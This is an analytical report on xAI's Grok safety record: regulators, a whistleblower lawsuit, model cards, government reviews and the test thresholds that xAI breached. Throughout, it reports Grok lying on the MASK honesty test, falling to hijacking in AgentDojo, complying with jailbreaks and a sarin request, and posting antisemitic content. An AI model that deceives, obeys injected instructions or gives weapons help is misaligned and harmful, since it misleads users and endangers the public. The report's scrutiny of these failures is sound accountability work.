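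Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can examine what the Grok account does on X, because people share content with one another there. It can't currently investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though the same model could make the same picture there. Ofcom explained that this is because of the way the Online Safety Act relates to chatbots.

The European Commission was also still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle published her commentary. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but she found that none of its three reports had mentioned Grok and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, though Vergnolle doubts new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the ones they have.

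French authorities have gone furthest. They searched X's Paris offices on February 3, and Musk ignored a summons for questioning in April. In May investigating judges took over the case, which had started with suspected manipulation of X's algorithms. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, the companies and Yaccarino under formal investigation. Yaccarino had left X months before the image scandal, so the request presumably concerns her earlier conduct. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), a vice-prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk in August, so the judges had apparently not placed him under one by then.

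Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster and temporarily blocked Grok. Branch credits these bans and the European investigations with forcing the stricter limits. The timing fits, although xAI was also under pressure from the press and the public.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

In June 2026 an insider put his name to complaints like those Wells had reported. Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early engineers and soon became a manager, sued xAI and SpaceX in California on June 9. He claims that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, and that the dismissal came abruptly, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. He wants damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal carried the Reuters report on the suit as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

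Kim blames his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, who he says defied Musk's instructions to do proper safety testing and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. This account is more generous to Musk than most criticism of xAI, and it may be accurate, at least for the dangers that worried Kim most. Musk could have wanted tests of whether the chatbot would help with weapons while still enjoying its sexual talk. His invitation to post "unhinged" material suggests he did enjoy it.

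Kim's complaint partly overlaps with Wells's story, in that both describe a company that pushed out people who objected. But her sources described sexual content and harassment, while his allegations range from discrimination to weapons of mass destruction. He had also been gone for about three months when edited photos began appearing in large numbers, so he can't be a firsthand witness to how xAI handled them. The Journal's sources were former employees, so he or his friends could have been among them, which would make the lawsuit less independent of the Journal's reporting than it looks.

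xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the suit. The company had another chance to answer in New York, where the City Council was holding hearings on AI safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify on October 5, according to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. SpaceXAI, as the company was now called, had to be subpoenaed, missed that session and appeared on October 16.

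Kim testified that day too. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that he told the council only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. That is close to the Post's figure for the safety team, though the two figures may cover slightly different jobs. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. Kim said his boss replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. So far, Kim is the only public source for that reply.

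The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs, who testified under oath that she didn't know about Kim's firing or his allegations. Menin told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. It is odd for a company to send a witness to a safety hearing who hasn't heard of a safety lawsuit that Reuters and Bloomberg had covered four months earlier. But a lobbyist might not know about an engineer's dismissal, and her answer neither confirmed nor denied what Kim said.

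No court appears to have ruled on Kim's claims yet. He has interests of his own. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, when bad publicity could hurt most, and he had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers he describes. But as a named plaintiff, he takes risks that the Journal's unnamed sources don't, because xAI's lawyers can question him under oath and produce his personnel file. He can also demand the company's emails about why it fired him. If the case gets that far, it could settle whether xAI punished him for his warnings, though it would provide much less evidence about why other people left.

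## Safety documents and official tests of Grok

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, without a system card. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, or what it had found. Other outlets led on this story. The Journal noted only, in Saeedy's article, that the measures xAI used to judge Grok's answers weren't public.

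### Grok 4 comes out without a safety report

xAI had promised more openness than this. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the company joined other developers in promising to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers at competing companies. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" in posts that Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes. He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also thought the animated companions worsened the emotional dependence that chatbots already cause. A safety researcher at Anthropic called the lack of reporting "reckless"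 and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for extra safeguards.

Barak acknowledged the conflict of interest and said competition wasn't his reason for speaking. Anyone could check whether a card existed, and Willison (2025), an independent developer, made the same complaint. OpenAI and Google weren't blameless either. Nolan pointed out that both had released models before the accompanying cards. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

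A bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members sent Musk a letter dated July 21 (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They asked what tests xAI ran before updating Grok, whether any covered antisemitism, and what checks it had actually added after the "unauthorized modification" in May. The letter also mentioned a May post by Grok that cast doubt on whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, which xAI had blamed on the same modification.

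The lawmakers set a deadline of August 11. On August 20, xAI published a safety framework and a model card for Grok 4, but neither document describes a test for antisemitism or any other hate speech.

### The framework and its first breach

The framework was also late. xAI had issued a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had found that the company missed its May 10 deadline.

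In the final version, xAI (2025) concentrated on the dangers of people using Grok to cause mass harm and of developers losing control of an AI system. It set a numerical limit for each. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK.

MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester first asks the model something in a situation where a lie would be useful, then asks again in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 43%, which is within the limit.

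The framework presents Grok's public replies on X as a safety advantage because xAI can monitor them and respond quickly. It also says xAI's models don't show high levels of worrying tendencies in real-world use. xAI published the framework six weeks after Grok spent hours praising Hitler on X before anyone switched it off.

xAI exceeded its own 50% limit on dishonesty almost immediately. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated August 26, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model and doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result didn't raise serious concerns, because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields.

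AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, spotted the violation. Its post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit applied to every release, with no exception for coding models. The Information reported the violation the week California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

AI Lab Watch criticized the limit itself. MASK doesn't count evasions and refusals as lies, so a model can pass while rarely telling the truth. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time. A model may also detect that it is being tested. And MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when told to, which has little to do with whether it would pursue hidden aims of its own.

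xAI's excuse isn't absurd, then. A programmer is in little danger from a tool that would lie about mammoths to sell zoo tickets. But xAI had chosen the test and set a generous limit, and it ignored that limit within a week. The breach is better evidence about the company's habits than about the danger of this particular model.

The same card also reports results from AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker tries to divert the model from its task and make it do something harmful, such as sending out private data. The attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time against Grok Code Fast 1, compared with 2% for Grok 4. For a coding tool, this looks worse than the result discussed above, because a hijacked tool that reads files and runs programs could do real damage. The card nevertheless describes the model as robust to this kind of attack.

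### A system prompt doing much of the work

The Grok 4 card suggests that the safeguards mattered because the model outperformed human experts on a test of practical virology, scoring 60% or 71%, depending on the version, against their 22.1%. xAI said the model almost never answered questions it should refuse, even when users tried to trick it. The company attributed much of this to the system prompt, which contained its refusal policy and a warning about such tricks. The prompt was also xAI's main defense against deception and political bias.

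To measure political bias, xAI asked Grok paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and checked whether the tone differed. Musk had called Grok's accurate answer on this subject a "major fail" in June. The test can detect a slanted tone, but not a false answer that Grok gives in the same tone to both questions.

AI Lab Watch doubted the refusal figures. About a week after the card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it had stopped doing so by the time the watchdog published its post. One request can't disprove the results of a test of thousands, but this was a simple one. The watchdog suggested that xAI's test questions might be unrealistically easy to refuse, perhaps because they stated a harmful purpose outright.

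xAI also changed the card without notice. The first version credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with testing Grok's hacking ability. Within two days xAI had removed the institute's name but kept the claim that third-party testing had found Grok weaker than a human professional. AI Lab Watch didn't know why xAI had made the change.

### What xAI publishes now

xAI has since published much more. In December 2025 xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply with the California law, and xAI (2026) issued another version in June. The company's *Trust & Safety* page promises a detailed card for each frontier model.

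xAI has also come to rely more on training. According to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, the company first trained that model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then used rewards to make it better at recognizing which requests to refuse.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) is about 40 pages long, and roughly a quarter of it covers safety. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of a standard set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. On another set, it complied with 3.9%, up from 1.5% for the previous model. The card also reports slightly more failures on questions about self-harm. Including these worse results makes the card somewhat more believable than if it had reported only improvements.

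Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate of 1.9% isn't comparable with the 71.9% of a year earlier, because xAI changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as lying. The change is reasonable, given examples like the zoo, but it makes the test much easier to pass.

Grok 4.6's virology score of 67.4% is harder to interpret. SpaceXAI says the model's results on dangerous knowledge fall below the framework's safety thresholds and indicate that it would give limited help to someone already trained. That may be true, since answering questions isn't the same as making a weapon. Still, the score is about three times the figure that xAI's earlier cards gave for human experts.

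The card has large gaps for anyone worried about another "MechaHitler", with no separate test for hate speech and no political-bias result. Grok 4.6 produces only text, so the card couldn't cover the image editing that caused the uproar in January. xAI also launched the model in coding and office software first, leaving X for later.

In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced an "entirely new safeguard stack" and called the model the strongest the company had tested at refusing requests and resisting jailbreaks. By the company's own measure, the model let through 3.3% of risky cybersecurity requests. On November 10, Musk said that its successor, Grok 4.8, had entered a later stage of training, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

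Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI received a failing grade in a July index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute grades strictly, and the top company, Anthropic, got only a C+. The grades came out before the Grok 4.6 card.

### What officials told the Journal

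The Journal reported in February 2026 that people inside the US government also had doubts about Grok. Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes the story's opening, which presents these doubts as part of a continuing disagreement over which AI models to use. Some officials wanted Grok, and others had spent more than a year arguing against it.

The National Security Agency conducted a classified review of several language models in November 2024. People familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal that it found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. The finding discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

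The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also turned Grok down during the Biden administration, which ended in January 2025. The Journal's sources said officials had trouble tracing the data behind the model, considered its safety guardrails weak and thought it fell short of federal standards for responsible AI. The sources also said xAI had done too little red teaming.

The office changed its approach under the new administration. In July 2025, the month of the "MechaHitler" posts, it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites an NBC report in which a former defense employee described xAI as a late addition to the group.

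The General Services Administration (GSA) also changed course on Grok. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out AI models, but left Grok off while a safety team examined it. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report that a planned deal with xAI had collapsed after the antisemitic posts. In September, the GSA announced an agreement to offer Grok to any federal agency for 42 cents until March 2027.

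Five months later, Grok still wasn't on USAi, the GSA's own platform, largely because of safety concerns, the Journal reported. The GSA was nonetheless selling Grok to other agencies. Officials had received orders to add xAI's logo to USAi, so the site displayed the logo without offering the model. A GSA team studying AI had sent the agency's leaders a report saying that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected a tendency toward "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

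The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos about Grok's safety and whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson resigned about two weeks before the article appeared. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI. When the Journal contacted him, he pointed to a LinkedIn post that praised his team and spoke of "impossible situations". The lines the Journal quoted from the post don't mention Grok, so the account of his reasons comes from other people.

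### The case for using Grok

The GSA and the Pentagon defended their decisions. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency had reviewed xAI's models rigorously, followed its procedures and was determined to keep Grok "on schedule". He probably meant keeping it on the GSA's schedule of approved purchases, not meeting a deadline. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, called xAI a "national champion" and said he looked forward to adding Grok to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, very soon. Neither man addressed a specific test result in the remarks the Journal quoted.

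Officials had also found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that refuses to imitate an enemy makes a poor opponent, so the permissiveness that worried the GSA's testers may have been an advantage here. War games are also a fairly low-risk setting, because everyone involved knows the enemy is simulated.

A dispute with Anthropic gave the Pentagon another reason to want Grok. The military had relied on Claude, but Anthropic prohibited its use for violence, weapons development and surveillance, and wouldn't agree to let the military use it for every lawful purpose. xAI agreed to those terms, which made it a convenient supplier regardless of the test results. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at a think tank, told the Journal that he didn't consider Grok and Claude equal in performance.

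Accepting all lawful uses of a model isn't a safety failure in itself, because a company can leave decisions about force to an elected government and still build a model that resists manipulation. The GSA's report was about the model's behavior, which contract terms can't fix.

Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* blamed political favoritism for the Pentagon's choice. Musk's ties to the administration make that suspicion understandable, but the quarrel with Anthropic could explain the timing on its own.

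In her March 15 letter, Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the classified-use agreement and for an account of how his department had dealt with the GSA's and NSA's concerns. She also asked whether it had put Grok through its usual testing and what would prevent the model from contributing to targeting mistakes, and she requested a response by March 30. Her questions suggest that the use of Grok in classified systems was still being planned. The agreement allowed xAI into those systems, but it doesn't show that anyone there had begun to rely on Grok.

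### How well the tests describe Grok

The NSA's review predates Grok 4 by eight months, and xAI has replaced that model several times since. The Journal's sources don't specify the security concerns, which may have involved the handling of data more than anything Grok wrote. The Pentagon's complaint about red teaming remains more relevant because it concerns how xAI works. AI Lab Watch independently made a similar criticism in September 2025, noting that the Grok 4 model card relied on safeguards but reported no attempt by red teams to break them.

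The Journal's sources also said recent tests had shown Grok to be unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which bad data corrupts the material behind a model's answers. Government testers probably could not have measured this directly, since they would have had to tamper with xAI's training data. They may instead have given Grok misleading documents and checked whether its answers relied on them. That would be a different weakness, though it would still matter to an intelligence analyst.

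Readers know the GSA report only through the passages that reached the Journal. The phrase "unguarded configurations" is an important qualification because it suggests that the testers ran Grok without some of its protective instructions or filters. SplxAI, which sells AI security services, tested Grok 4 with and without protective instructions in July 2025. The model did terribly without them and far better with them. SplxAI has a commercial interest in this result, but it agrees with xAI's own account of how much the system prompt affected Grok's behavior.

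A test without a system prompt may therefore reveal little about the Grok that people use in an app. It is a better guide to what a developer or a government agency gets when it builds its own tool on the model. Such a test was realistic in July 2025, because xAI apparently didn't add its instructions against misuse until late August. By then, according to the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, the company was inserting a safety prompt before whatever a customer wrote.

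Willison relayed a sharper objection from another developer, Ian Bicking, who argued that changing the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If so, the bad instructions in July don't excuse xAI, because a better-trained model would have resisted them. Bicking's claim is too sweeping, since people do get around other models' safeguards, but he is right to compare Grok with those models.

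Microsoft's findings support him. The company sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service. Its *Grok 4* page warns customers that Microsoft's own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than the other models it tested and sells in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, which competes with xAI, but as a seller of Grok 4 it has a reason to speak well of the model.

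Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) is more relevant to the finished product. The nonprofit, which advises parents, tested the publicly available version of Grok and rated its risk "Unacceptable" in January 2026, during the uproar over edited images.
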